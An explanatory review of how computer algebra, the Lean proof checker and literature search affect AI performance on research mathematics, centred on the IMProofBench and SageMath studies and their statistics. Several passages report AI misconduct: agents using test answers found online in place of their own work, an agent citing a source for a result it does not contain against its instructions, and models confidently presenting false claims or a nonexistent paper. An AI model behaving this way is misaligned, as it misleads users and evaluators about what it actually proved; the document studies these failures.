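# Do tools improve AI performance on research mathematics? Computer algebra, proof checkers and literature search

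## The tools, and how their effect is measured

AI systems for mathematical research are usually built around a large language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. While it works, the model can use ordinary software: programs for exact computation, programs that check formal proofs, and search engines for the mathematical literature. Since January 2026 such systems have settled open problems, at first minor ones. In November L. Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers, and released the proof in a formal language that a computer can check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the history. It is hard to tell from the results alone how much the tools contributed, because a system with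 tools also tends to run longer, make more attempts and get different instructions than the bare model.

### Research problems and competition problems

Much of the earlier testing of language models used competition problems, such as those from the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. Liu compares these competitions to chess because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of old problems to train on. Research has none of these features, and a conjecture may be false, or true but beyond every known method.

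Length also makes proofs harder to get right. They run from a few pages to hundreds, and one wrong lemma (an intermediate result) invalidates everything that depends on it. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, calculates that if each step is right with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, an argument of 1,000 steps is entirely right with probability 0.99^1000, about 0.004%. For 100 steps, the probability is about 37%. Independence is a crude assumption, since people and models reread and repair their work, but the calculation explains why a model that does well on one page of reasoning can fail on fifty.

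A research proof also relies on other people's theorems, each with its own conditions, and published papers contain mistakes. There is no answer key, so someone has to read the argument and find out whether the result is new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a problem from China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test.

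### What each tool returns

Computer algebra systems and code interpreters compute values for the model. A computer algebra system, such as SageMath or GAP, works exactly with formulas and algebraic structures, so it keeps 1/3 as a fraction instead of rounding it to 0.333. A code interpreter is more general because it runs any program the model writes, usually in Python, and returns the output. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) gave its models both tools, along with web search. The returned value is exact, but it won't answer the question if the model's program counts the wrong objects.

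Most of the work in this area uses a proof checker called Lean. A person or machine writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In practice, proofs build on Mathlib, a community library that already holds many formal definitions and theorems, instead of starting from the axioms. *LeanFlow* (2026) describes a checking program that shows the error message next to the step that failed, along with the facts available at that point and what remains to be proved. A model can use this feedback to repair one line instead of starting again, and agents such as AlphaProof Nexus rely on such feedback when they work on open problems.

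When a proof checker accepts a proof, it confirms one exact formal statement, relative to the checker's axioms and library, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues explain in *From Solvers to Research* (2026). It doesn't check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. A formal statement that misses the original meaning is usually called a misformalization. Suppose the Lean version of a theorem about whole numbers greater than 2 mistakenly concerns whole numbers that are both greater than 2 and smaller than 2. No such numbers exist, so Lean will accept a one-line proof of any claim about them.

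Literature search returns a document, or sometimes a single theorem from one. Matlas, a search engine for mathematical statements, covers 8.51 million of them, from about 435,000 papers and more than 1,900 textbooks. Whoever uses a result has to check it. Liu describes an agent, Rethlas, that proved a new theorem about algebraic groups in 44 minutes. The proof needed a result from a copyrighted book, and the agent's instructions required it to quote every outside result in full. The agent instead cited a survey from a mathematician's homepage, but the survey's version of the result lacked the assertion that the proof used. The survey exists, and nothing in Liu's account suggests that its theorem is wrong. The citation still counts as false, because the term covers real papers cited for results they do not contain as well as papers that do not exist.

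### One run of an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, connected to them by a program called the harness. The model reads its context, which is all the text it has so far, and writes more text. When that text contains a tool request in a set format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

In an invented task, two candidates, A and B, each receive n votes, and an official counts the votes one at a time. In how many of the possible orders is A never behind?

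The model first writes a Python program that lists every order for n = 1 to 5 and counts the ones that qualify. The interpreter returns 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Another call counts all the orders and returns 2, 6, 20, 70, 252. Dividing each total by the matching count gives 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, so the model guesses that the answer is C(2n, n)/(n + 1), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose which n of the 2n votes go to A. The guess is correct, so a test that grades only the formula would give full marks at this point, even though the model has no proof.

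It then uses the literature search to look for results about one candidate staying ahead during a count, and finds the ballot theorem, a classical result. If A gets p votes and B gets q, with p greater than q, then A is strictly ahead throughout the count in a fraction (p − q)/(p + q) of all orders of counting the votes.

The ballot theorem does not apply directly to the task. It requires an overall winner, A, who stays strictly ahead throughout the count, whereas the task ends in a tie and allows A to be level along the way. Suppose the model's first draft misses these differences and applies the theorem with p and q both equal to n. If the draft is written in Lean and a formal version of the theorem is available, the checker stops at the line that applies the theorem and returns the condition it could not prove, n < n.

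The repair is to give A one extra vote and count it first. A is strictly ahead throughout the longer count exactly when A is never behind in the rest of it. Any count in which A is always strictly ahead must start with a vote for A, so this construction includes all such counts. With p = n + 1 and q = n, the theorem gives a fraction 1/(2n + 1) of C(2n + 1, n) orders, which simplifies to C(2n, n)/(n + 1). Lean accepts the new version and the loop ends.

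### Cases and proof

Five matching cases made the guess plausible. A hundred would have made it more plausible but would not have settled the case n = 101. The standard warning is a statement from 1919 known as George Pólya's conjecture. It concerns the number of prime factors of a whole number, counted with repeats, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The conjecture is that, for every x from 2 upwards, the numbers up to x with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count. Up to 10, there are five of each: 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 have an even count, and 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd count.

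The numerical support for Pólya's conjecture at the time consisted of calculations up to 1,500, as Humphries recounts in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011). Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958, and Tanaka later found that the smallest x at which the conjecture fails is 906,150,257. A program that tested the first nine hundred million values would have found no exception. Ingham's earlier theoretical work was a better hint that the conjecture was false, since it showed that the conjecture would force an unlikely relation among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

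In a related problem, each number n in the count has a weight of 1 divided by the fourth root of n. Mossinghoff and Trudgian calculated that the odd side then leads at every x from 11 to a trillion, but they conjecture that the lead switches sides infinitely often.

Finite computation does settle some questions. A computer can refute a general claim by finding one counterexample. It can also finish a proof once an argument has reduced the problem to finitely many cases, as in Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem. Checking 100 points is enough to show that two polynomials of degree below 100 are the same, because a theorem guarantees that if they agree at those points, they agree everywhere. The agent had no such theorem for its five vote counts.

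### What a tool might change

A tool can raise a system's score on final answers without improving its proofs. Final answers are easy to grade because a program can compare two numbers, but Schmitt and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut without solving the problem. For example, it can guess a formula from small cases. Judging whether a proof is valid requires an expert or a formal version of the proof. Citations have to be checked separately, since an argument that looks sound may cite real papers and misstate one of them. Checking that a result is new requires a literature search, which proof checkers don't perform. Jiang and colleagues therefore want separate evidence on these points, as well as an account of the resources a system used.

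Tools often increase the amount of computation an AI uses, which is easy to overlook when measuring their effect. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports that agents that operate websites generally used more tokens when they had tools, partly because they had to search through large tool libraries.

### Separating the tool from everything else

The basic method is ablation, which means running the system with and without one component on the same problems and comparing the results. With two tools, a two-by-two experiment tests all four combinations (neither tool, each one alone, and both). The additional runs are useful because tools can overlap.

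In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5.2 translate only the statements of 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean. They varied whether the agent could compile its drafts and read Lean's error messages, and whether it could look up names and definitions in Mathlib or search the web. They also varied access to a specialised translation model, which made little difference on average; the figures below come from the runs without it. A translation counted as a success if it compiled and two judging models both rated it faithful to the original.

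| | No Lean feedback | Lean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Search | 33% | 62% |

Search adds 13.25 percentage points to the bare model's score, but only 0.75 points to the score of an agent that already has Lean feedback. The smaller gain is three theorems out of 400 and could easily be chance. The measured effect of search therefore depends on whether an experiment adds it to the bare model or removes it from the full system. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Search probably adds little to Lean feedback because the lookups and the compiler draw on the same copy of Lean and Mathlib, so the error messages already contain much of what a lookup would return.

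The model with neither tool made a single attempt, while the agents in the table's other cells could take up to 24 steps. The rise from 19.75% to 61.25% therefore includes whatever a model gains from having more tries. This compute confound affects many comparisons of systems with and without tools. A fair control would give the model without tools the same number of tokens or attempts. The comparison between search alone and feedback alone is better evidence that Lean's messages themselves help, because both ran in the loop, which largely removes the confound.

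Comparisons of whole research systems mix in even more factors besides tools. Liu reports that a system named Danus solved a problem about matroids, which are combinatorial structures that generalise linear independence, while GPT-5.5 Pro alone made no progress on it. Danus ran seven worker agents over about five days and proved 3,157 intermediate facts, of which the main theorem needed 499. "Alone" here means through the model's web interface, and such interfaces normally include search and code execution. The comparison sets a large organised effort against a small one and hardly tests the effect of tools.

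The wording of the prompt, the instructions that the model receives, can also raise or lower its score. To guard against this, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues kept the prompt identical in every run except for the list of available tools, as did *Beyond Compilation* (2026). *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also tested a dummy tool, which the model can call but which returns nothing useful. The problems were school arithmetic padded with distracting sentences. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% of them by plain reasoning, 86.8% when the prompt imposed the format of tool calls but offered no tool, 48.8% with a dummy calculator, and 76.6% with a working one. The model thus scored 28 points higher with the working calculator than with the dummy, but 14 points lower than with plain reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini is small and by now old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

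An average score can also hide which problems a model solves only with a tool. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, examined two agents that run code to inspect images and solve problems about them. For one agent, 93% of the problems it solved with tools were also solved by at least one of two tool-free versions. For the other, the figure was 96%. Counting a success by either version raises the overlap somewhat, and neither agent does research mathematics. Evaluators of mathematical tools can still list the problems solved only with tools and then rerun them, since luck alone will put a few on the list.

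### When the search finds the answer

Test questions and their answers are often posted on public websites, so an agent with web access may find the answer key. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call it search-time contamination when a search returns a page derived from the test that contains clues to an answer. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions across many fields. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test, including answers, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. In one log, the agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%.

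Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sort leaks of test material into three levels of severity: a search result only names the test, a page reproduces the question or the passage behind it, or a page contains both the question and the answer. On six sets of mostly medical questions, they estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. Turning search on raised their main agent's score by much more, from 15.4% to 24.8% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

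To check whether agents were looking up answers, Han and colleagues compared ordinary runs with runs that had no search, runs that blocked one site, and runs that excluded pages newer than the test. These controls catch less in mathematics, where a theorem can appear in an old paper in different notation, as a special case of a larger result, or, like Erdős problem 397, in a contest for teenagers. A list of blocked sites can't cover all these sources, and a date filter lets through any page older than the test. Finding the theorem is useful to someone who needs it, but the run then measures how well the agent searches and gives little evidence of how well it proves theorems.

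## IMProofBench: research problems with and without software and web search

IMProofBench keeps its problems private, so an agent with web access shouldn't find the answer key online. It also tests five models with and without software and web search. Three of them gave more correct final answers with these tools, by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points, and the other two scored about the same either way. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 scored almost 10 points lower with both a code interpreter and web search than with web search alone.

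### The problems and the tools

IMProofBench contains 77 problems written by mathematicians, each reviewed by at least one other expert before it was included. They range in level from oral exams in graduate courses to research papers, and their authors described 23 as open. The guidelines exclude problems that mathematical software can solve directly. Algebraic geometry is heavily represented because the organisers work in that field and mostly asked colleagues for contributions.

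Each problem has a main question that asks for a proof. Most also have subquestions, 129 in total, with short answers that a program can grade. Schmitt and colleagues published a sample problem about stable graphs, along with the models' attempts at it. A stable graph is a connected network with a whole number (0 or more) on every vertex, and any vertex numbered 0 must have at least three edge ends attached. Its genus g is the number of independent cycles plus the sum of the numbers on the vertices. The main question asks for a formula for N_g, the number of different stable graphs of genus g with exactly three edges. The subquestions ask for N_3, N_8 and N_10000, which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276.

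The correct formula is a cubic polynomial in g, with some coefficients that depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6. GPT-5 worked out from theory that the formula must have this shape, computed values in Python, and fitted a polynomial for each remainder. It also found that g = 2 is an exception, where the general formula gives 3 but only 2 such graphs exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the first three values correctly and then claimed that N_g is a quadratic polynomial. A polynomial of degree at most two passes through any three such points, so these values were no evidence for the claim. Gemini still got credit for N_3 = 9.

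In the standard setup, a model runs as an agent that can use Python, SageMath, web search and a Bash command line. The command line gives access to many specialised programs, including GAP and the proof checker Lean, although the main question asks for an ordinary written proof. Each tool call can run for up to 15 minutes. The agent can use up to 300,000 tokens on the main question and 100,000 on each subquestion, and it rarely comes close to these limits. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use their own company's web search, while Gemini models use Tavily, an outside service. Differences in performance between models may therefore be partly due to their search engines.

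### Final answers with and without tools

Schmitt and colleagues also ran five models without this setup to measure its effect. The models answered the same kinds of questions in the same order, but had no tools and no separate command for submitting an answer. The table gives their accuracy on the subquestions.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43.1% | 57.5% | +14.4 |
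| GPT-5.2 | 63.1% | 73.5% | +10.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | 72.6% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 54.5% | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.4% | 39.5% | −0.9 |

The average gain from tools is 7.2 points, but none of the five models' gains is very close to that. Tools also change the ranking. Grok 4 scores almost 9 points below GPT-5 without them and 3 points above it with them. The newer OpenAI and Google models gained much more than their predecessors, perhaps because they had learned to use tools better. Grok 4 doesn't fit that pattern, since it came out before GPT-5 but gained more than any other model.

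Schmitt and colleagues did not match compute between the two conditions, so the compute confound affects this comparison too. With tools, the harness continues the conversation until the model submits an answer, and after each turn it shows the model how many tokens it has used. The runs without tools lack this loop.

This comparison is easy to miss because the first version of the benchmark paper, which covered 39 problems, did not include it. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, cite that version and write that IMProofBench has no controlled tool-free ablation. Their preprint is dated 9 July 2026, one day before the revision that includes the comparison.

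### GPT-5 with one tool at a time

GPT-5's small overall gain led Schmitt and colleagues to test web search and the code interpreter separately, again on final answers.

| | No code interpreter | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| Web search | 60.3% | 50.4% |

Web search raises GPT-5's score by 8.4 points when the model has no Python interpreter, and by 0.1 points when it has one. The Python interpreter lowers the score by 1.6 points without web search and by 9.9 points with it. If the separate effects added up, GPT-5 with both tools would score 51.9 + 8.4 − 1.6 = 58.7%. It scored 50.4%, so the interaction is −8.3 points. The full agent, which also has SageMath, Bash and the submission command, scored 54.5%, which is higher than the score with only the Python interpreter and web search, but lower than the score with web search alone.

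In their discussion, Schmitt and colleagues mention gains of up to 10% from search and a drop of 10% from code. The search figure is a generous rounding of 8.4. The drop from code appears in the table only where GPT-5 can also search the web, so it doesn't show that a code interpreter generally lowers GPT-5's score by 10 points.

Their explanation is that GPT-5 overuses the interpreter, treating mathematical problems as programming tasks, and that this distracts it from reasoning. That is plausible, but if distraction were the only cause, access to code should also clearly lower the score when search is off, and there the loss is only 1.6 points. The full agent's result also fits this explanation poorly, since that agent has more ways to compute than the one with Python and search but scored 4.1 points higher.

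Perhaps GPT-5 writes a program when it would otherwise have looked up a theorem. This narrower version of the idea fits the table better, because GPT-5 would then score about the same with both tools as with code alone, and the two scores are 50.4% and 50.3%. One could test this by counting how often GPT-5 searches with and without the interpreter. The published counts of tool calls cover only the full agent, so they don't allow this comparison.

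Computation did help in some cases. GPT-5 used GAP to read entries from the character table of a sporadic group, a large table of numbers that would be hard to reconstruct by reasoning. Grok 4 solved a counting problem by having SageMath expand the exponential of a generating function, a power series whose coefficients are the counts. Schmitt and colleagues judged from the full logs that these calculations were decisive, but they picked the examples as illustrations. Elsewhere in the logs, models wrote invalid code for specialised packages, failed repeatedly, and wrote their own version in Python instead.

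IMProofBench also takes every model's use of all four types of tool as a strong indication that all the tools are useful. GPT-5's results are a reason to doubt this inference. A model can call a tool often and get nothing from it, or even do worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost four times as many calls as any other model in the main comparison, but it had no tool-free run, so we can't tell how many of them mattered.

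### How much of this could be chance

Schmitt and colleagues don't state how many questions or runs are behind each percentage in the two tables, so the sampling error can only be estimated roughly. If each figure comes from a single run on all 129 subquestions, weighted equally, the standard error for a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/129), or about 4.4 points. For a difference between two independent scores near 50%, it is √2 times as large, or about 6.2 points.

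This is probably too pessimistic, because both conditions use the same questions and some of the noise cancels. If adding a tool changed the outcome on one question in five, some for the better and some for the worse, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. The gains of Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would then be between 2.4 and 3.7 standard errors. They are probably not all luck. The differences for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same table are too small to distinguish from zero.

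For the separate tools, the 9.9-point loss from code is about 2.5 standard errors on the same assumption. The interaction of −8.3 points is less certain. It combines four scores, so its standard error is about 5.5 points, which puts it only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The loss from code is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is the largest of several noisy differences.

The surprising results for GPT-5 all depend on its score of 60.3% with web search alone. Its other four scores lie between 50.3% and 54.5%. If the search-only run went well by chance, that alone would produce the large gain from search, the large loss from code and the interaction between them. Repeating that condition a few times would be the easiest way to check.

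The actual error may be larger or smaller than these estimates. Subquestions of the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the effective sample size smaller than 129. The ablation may also have used fewer questions, since the benchmark was still growing. Averaging repeated runs would reduce the error, and the reported scores may be such averages. Two of GPT-5's scores differ by 0.1 points, but one question in 129 is worth about 0.8 points, so two single runs with equally weighted questions could not differ by so little. Either the scores average several runs, or they weight questions by the points that the authors assigned (as the benchmark does for its main scores), or both.

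### Proofs

The comparisons with and without tools do not cover proofs. Mathematicians graded the proofs separately, on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). The grader was often the person who had written the problem, and graders did not know which model had produced which answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, with complete solutions to an estimated 49% of the problems. The standard error is about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 63%.

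All of these proofs came from agents with tools, and nobody graded proofs by the same models without them, so the benchmark can't show whether tools make proofs better or worse. In the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5 had the best result, with complete proofs for 22% of the problems. The increase from 22% to 49% can't be attributed to tools, because GPT-5 also had them and the set of problems has since grown.

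The correlation between a model's score on the final-answer subquestions and its proof grade is 0.51 across some forty questions that have both. In a simple linear fit, the subquestion scores therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in proof grades. Schmitt and colleagues call final answers a useful proxy, but say that human grading adds essential nuance.

In the stable graph problem, a model can use a program to count the graphs for g = 8 without finding the general formula. Tools most obviously help with subquestions of this kind. GPT-5.4 earned 84% of the available points on subquestions and 49% for complete proofs, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same questions. A 10-point gain in final answers could therefore come from better arguments, or just from more special cases that the model worked out by computer.

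Noise in the grading probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is. To check reliability, several people independently graded answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 3, giving 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were the same in 56.2% of pairs and within one point of each other in 89.6%. Some disagreed because a second grader did not know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied, and so marked a correct step as wrong. Schmitt and colleagues expect fewer such mistakes from the main graders, who know their own problems better.

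Graders agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of the pairs, but on whether the logic was faulty in only 66.7%. For invented facts, such as theorems or papers that don't exist, agreement was 74.4%. Two people who each flagged a random 15% of answers would agree about as often (74.5%), because most answers would get no flag from either. The grades for overall progress are usable, but comparisons between models on particular kinds of error are shaky.

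With that caution, faulty logic was the most common error. Graders found it in 40% of the answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while calculation errors, conceptual errors and invented facts each appeared in well under 20%. A typical bad proof contains a single false claim or an extra assumption that makes the problem much easier. The model often presents it confidently, for example as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut independently, so agreement from a second model can be misleading. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that the models deliberately hid these mistakes.

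The models also almost always gave a definite answer, even to the hardest open problems, although users strongly prefer no answer to a convincing but wrong proof. The instructions may encourage this by requiring a detailed mathematical argument without mentioning the option of giving up. The harness also prompts a model to continue if it stops without submitting. Testing a prompt that allows models to give up would show how much the wording contributes to the problem.

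### The open problem that models solved

Schmitt and colleagues count one open problem as solved. It is apparently the one in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025), where Schmitt, the benchmark's lead author, presents GPT-5's proof and describes how various models performed on the question.

The problem is about descendant integrals, a family of numbers from algebraic geometry. Each number depends on a genus g and a list of n exponents, which are whole numbers that add up to 3g − 3 + n. The conjecture was that for fixed g and n, the integral is largest when the exponents are balanced, meaning that no two of them differ by more than 1. For g = 0, the integral equals (n − 3)! divided by the product of the factorials of the exponents. When n = 6, for example, the balanced list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6, and the list 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1. No such explicit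 formula exists for higher genus.

GPT-5's proof changes two exponents at a time and keeps the others fixed. Suppose the two add up to q, and let S_t be the value of the integral when the first is t and the second is q − t. Swapping the two exponents doesn't change the integral, so S_t = S_(q−t). The Khovanskii–Teissier inequality, a general result in geometry, gives S_t² ≥ S_(t−1) × S_(t+1), so the ratio S_(t+1)/S_t never increases as t grows. By symmetry, each ratio in the second half of the sequence is the reciprocal of one in the first half. The ratios in the first half are therefore at least 1, which means S_t never decreases as t increases towards q/2.

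So if one exponent is larger than another by 2 or more, moving one unit from the larger to the smaller never reduces the integral. Repeating this step leads to a balanced list, which proves the conjecture.

The models had access to SageMath, and some used it to confirm the conjecture for small values of g and n. The proof came from recognising that a known inequality applied, and Schmitt does not attribute this idea to a tool. Several runs of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro found the same strategy, while the only run of GPT-5.1 failed. Other models proved only the case g = 0 or claimed incorrect counterexamples. At least one cited a 2018 article in the *Journal of Differential Geometry* that does not exist, although the benchmark's agents can search the web. Schmitt considers the theorem neat and new, but borderline for publication in mathematics.

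Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, later wrote a version of the balancing argument for the proof checker Lean, with some help from GPT-5.2. The work took about a day, and Schmitt, who had never used Lean, did not edit the code. The Lean theorem covers any symmetric, positive function that satisfies the inequality. Lean did not yet have the geometry needed to show that descendant integrals have these properties, so Schmitt wrote that part of the proof by hand.

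## SageMath: computer algebra on 133 problems from recent papers

On IMProofBench, a code interpreter did not help GPT-5 and may have hurt it. But when Snopov and Magai tested 15 models on 133 research problems in July 2026, every model solved more problems with the computer algebra system SageMath than without it. The average gain was 9.7 points, ranging from 1.5 for Kimi K2.7 to 27.8 for Qwen 3.7-Max. Some of the improvement probably comes from longer reasoning, because the models used between 4.5 and 99 times as many tokens with tools. Snopov and Magai also left out problems for which SageMath looked useless.

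### From theorems to test questions

The problems come from RealMath, a benchmark that turns theorems from recent papers into questions with one exact answer. One source paper proves that the Peisert graph, a network of q vertices built from a finite field, contains q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48 triangles. The matching question is how many triangles the graph contains, as a function of q.

Few theorems fit this format. In one batch of about 4,000 papers described in *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025), a language model kept 407 of 14,747 theorems, or less than 3%. It discarded inequalities, because a weaker bound would also be true and would be hard to grade, and theorems that are interesting only for their proofs. The full mathematics set has 633 questions from more than 9,000 papers. *First Proof* (2026), which proposes another research benchmark, notes that the method favours fields with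 "constructive" theorems, such as probability and statistics. In RealMath's own breakdown, the largest groups are number theory and combinatorics, each with over 20% of the questions.

Snopov and Magai kept 300 problems whose answers they could express in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. They then used a language model to pick out the 219 for which SageMath could at least help to test candidate answers. From these they chose 133, so that a few fields would not dominate. The answer is a number for 60 problems and a formula with variables for the other 73.

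### Fifteen models in two conditions

Without tools, the model reasons and returns an answer. With tools, it runs as an agent that can execute SageMath code and look up the software's documentation through a service called Context7. SageMath gives Python-style access to several specialised programs, including GAP for groups, Singular for polynomials and PARI/GP for number theory. Schmitt and colleagues also list its built-in support for graphs, matroids and other combinatorial structures.

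The agent can make up to 15 tool calls per problem. Each SageMath call starts a fresh interpreter with 4 GB of memory and can run for up to 45 seconds. The interpreter has no internet access, so the agent can't use it to find the original paper. Every model attempted every problem once in each condition, for a total of 3,990 runs.

To grade an answer, SymPy subtracts the reference answer and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This can fail when equivalent formulas look very different, so three models judge the rejected answers by majority vote. The judges accepted 747 answers that SymPy had rejected, about a third of all those that received credit. They were unanimous in 97.2% of their verdicts. However, all three (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) were also being tested, so they sometimes judged their own answers. Snopov and Magai inspected 30% of these cases by hand,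 and they warn against reading much into small differences between models.

The table lists the share of problems each model solved. The last column counts the SageMath calls that failed because of an error in the model's code.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Code errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | +27.8 | 135 |
| MiniMax M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% | +17.3 | 206 |
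| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% | +15.8 | 459 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 30.8% | 42.1% | +11.3 | 246 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.7% | 72.9% | +11.2 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52.6% | 63.2% | +10.6 | 150 |
| GLM 5.2 | 53.4% | 62.4% | +9.0 | 139 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | +7.5 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | +7.5 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.4% | 66.9% | +7.5 | 62 |
| Fugu-Ultra | 66.9% | 72.9% | +6.0 | 38 |
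| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.7% | 66.9% | +5.2 | 236 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | +3.8 | 313 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 69.9% | +3.0 | 141 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 57.1% | 58.6% | +1.5 | 323 |

Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra coordinates several agents, while the others are single models. GPT-5.5 scored highest in both conditions. Models with low scores had more room to improve and mostly gained more, but Grok 4.3 started slightly below Qwen and gained only 3.8 points.

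Snopov and Magai report that open-weight models, which anyone can download, gained 15.3 points on average, compared with 6.5 for closed models. The figures in the table average 15.3 only without Kimi. With Kimi, the average gain for the seven open-weight models is 13.3 points, still about twice that of closed models.

### How certain the gains are

GPT-5.5 solved 90 of the 133 problems without tools and 100 with them. Snopov and Magai use 95% Wilson intervals to show the uncertainty in these scores. The intervals are about 59% to 75% without tools and 67% to 82% with them.

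The two intervals overlap between 67% and 75%, but that is weak evidence against a real gain. As on IMProofBench, both conditions use the same problems, so some of the noise cancels. A paired comparison uses this by counting only the problems whose outcome changed, and tests whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain.

GPT-5.5 gained ten more problems than it lost. If it gained ten and lost none, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If it gained 25 and lost 15, the probability would be about 15%. Both cases produce the same two overall scores, so we can't tell from the scores which is closer to the truth.

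The results for Claude Opus 4.7 show how much the pairing can matter. Its two intervals, about 53% to 69% and 65% to 80%, also overlap, but it gained 16 problems with tools and lost only one, for a net gain of 15. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.03% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained seven problems and lost three, which could easily be luck.

Repeated runs would also help, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 questions and a model that answers half of them correctly. To be statistically significant, a difference between two models has to be about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one that averages over many runs. By that standard, most of the individual gains in the table are too small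 to be convincing from single runs. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence. If tools made no difference, each model's score would be about as likely to fall as to rise, and all 15 scores would rise in only about one in 33,000 studies.

### Where computation helped

The largest gain was in combinatorics, where the average score rose by 18.7 points, from 41% to 60%. Many problems in this field involve counting objects of some kind, and a program can list the small ones. One problem concerns certain permutations of length 2n that alternate between falling and rising. GPT-5.5 counted them for small n and got 1, 2, 6, 14, 35, 89. It then wrote a faster program to produce more terms and compared the results with combinations of the Motzkin numbers, a well-known sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 4, 9, 21, 51, 127.

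The formula it found is M_(n+1) − 2M_(n−1) + M_(n−3), where M_n is the Motzkin number with index n, counting from M_0 = 1. For n = 6 this gives 127 − 42 + 4 = 89. The question specified that the answer involves Motzkin numbers, which made the search much easier.

Classical analysis gained 12 points, and the study of rings and algebras gained 10.7. Number theory gained only 4.5, where the starting score was already 70%. Partial differential equations had the smallest gain of any field, 2.2 points, perhaps because a numerical solution to one equation is often little help in finding the exact formula that a question asks for. The figures for single fields are rough, since some fields contain very few problems (probability has nine).

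The group theory results are more surprising, because SageMath includes GAP, a system built for group theory, yet no model solved more than 44% of the problems. With tools, the average rose by 10.4 points because weaker models caught up, but the strongest closed models did not improve, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse. Having the right software is evidently not enough if the model can't reduce the question to something the software can compute. In algebraic topology, GPT-5.5, Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.7 each solved more than half of the problems with tools, while seven other models solved none.

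The gains also depended on the kind of answer required. Qwen's score on problems that ask for a formula rose from 27% to 63%. GPT-5.5 already scored 68% on these and gained at most five points, so most of the ten extra problems it solved had numerical answers.

### Checking an answer and searching for one

Most runs with tools were either very short or as long as the rules allowed. GPT-5.5, Fugu-Ultra and the two Opus models finished more than half of the problems within four rounds. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.8 SageMath calls per problem and often needed only one. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged almost 12. It used up its budget on 90 of the 133 problems, and Kimi did the same on 86.

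Snopov and Magai suggest that strong models mainly use SageMath to verify an answer they have already reached by reasoning, whereas weak ones use it to search for an answer. Verifying an answer often takes much less work than finding one. For example, *Neurosymbolic Discovery of Algebraic Graph Constructions* (2026) describes an agent that uses SageMath to find algebraic recipes for given graphs. Finding a candidate recipe means exploring a huge number of possibilities, but checking one takes a single test of whether two graphs have the same structure.

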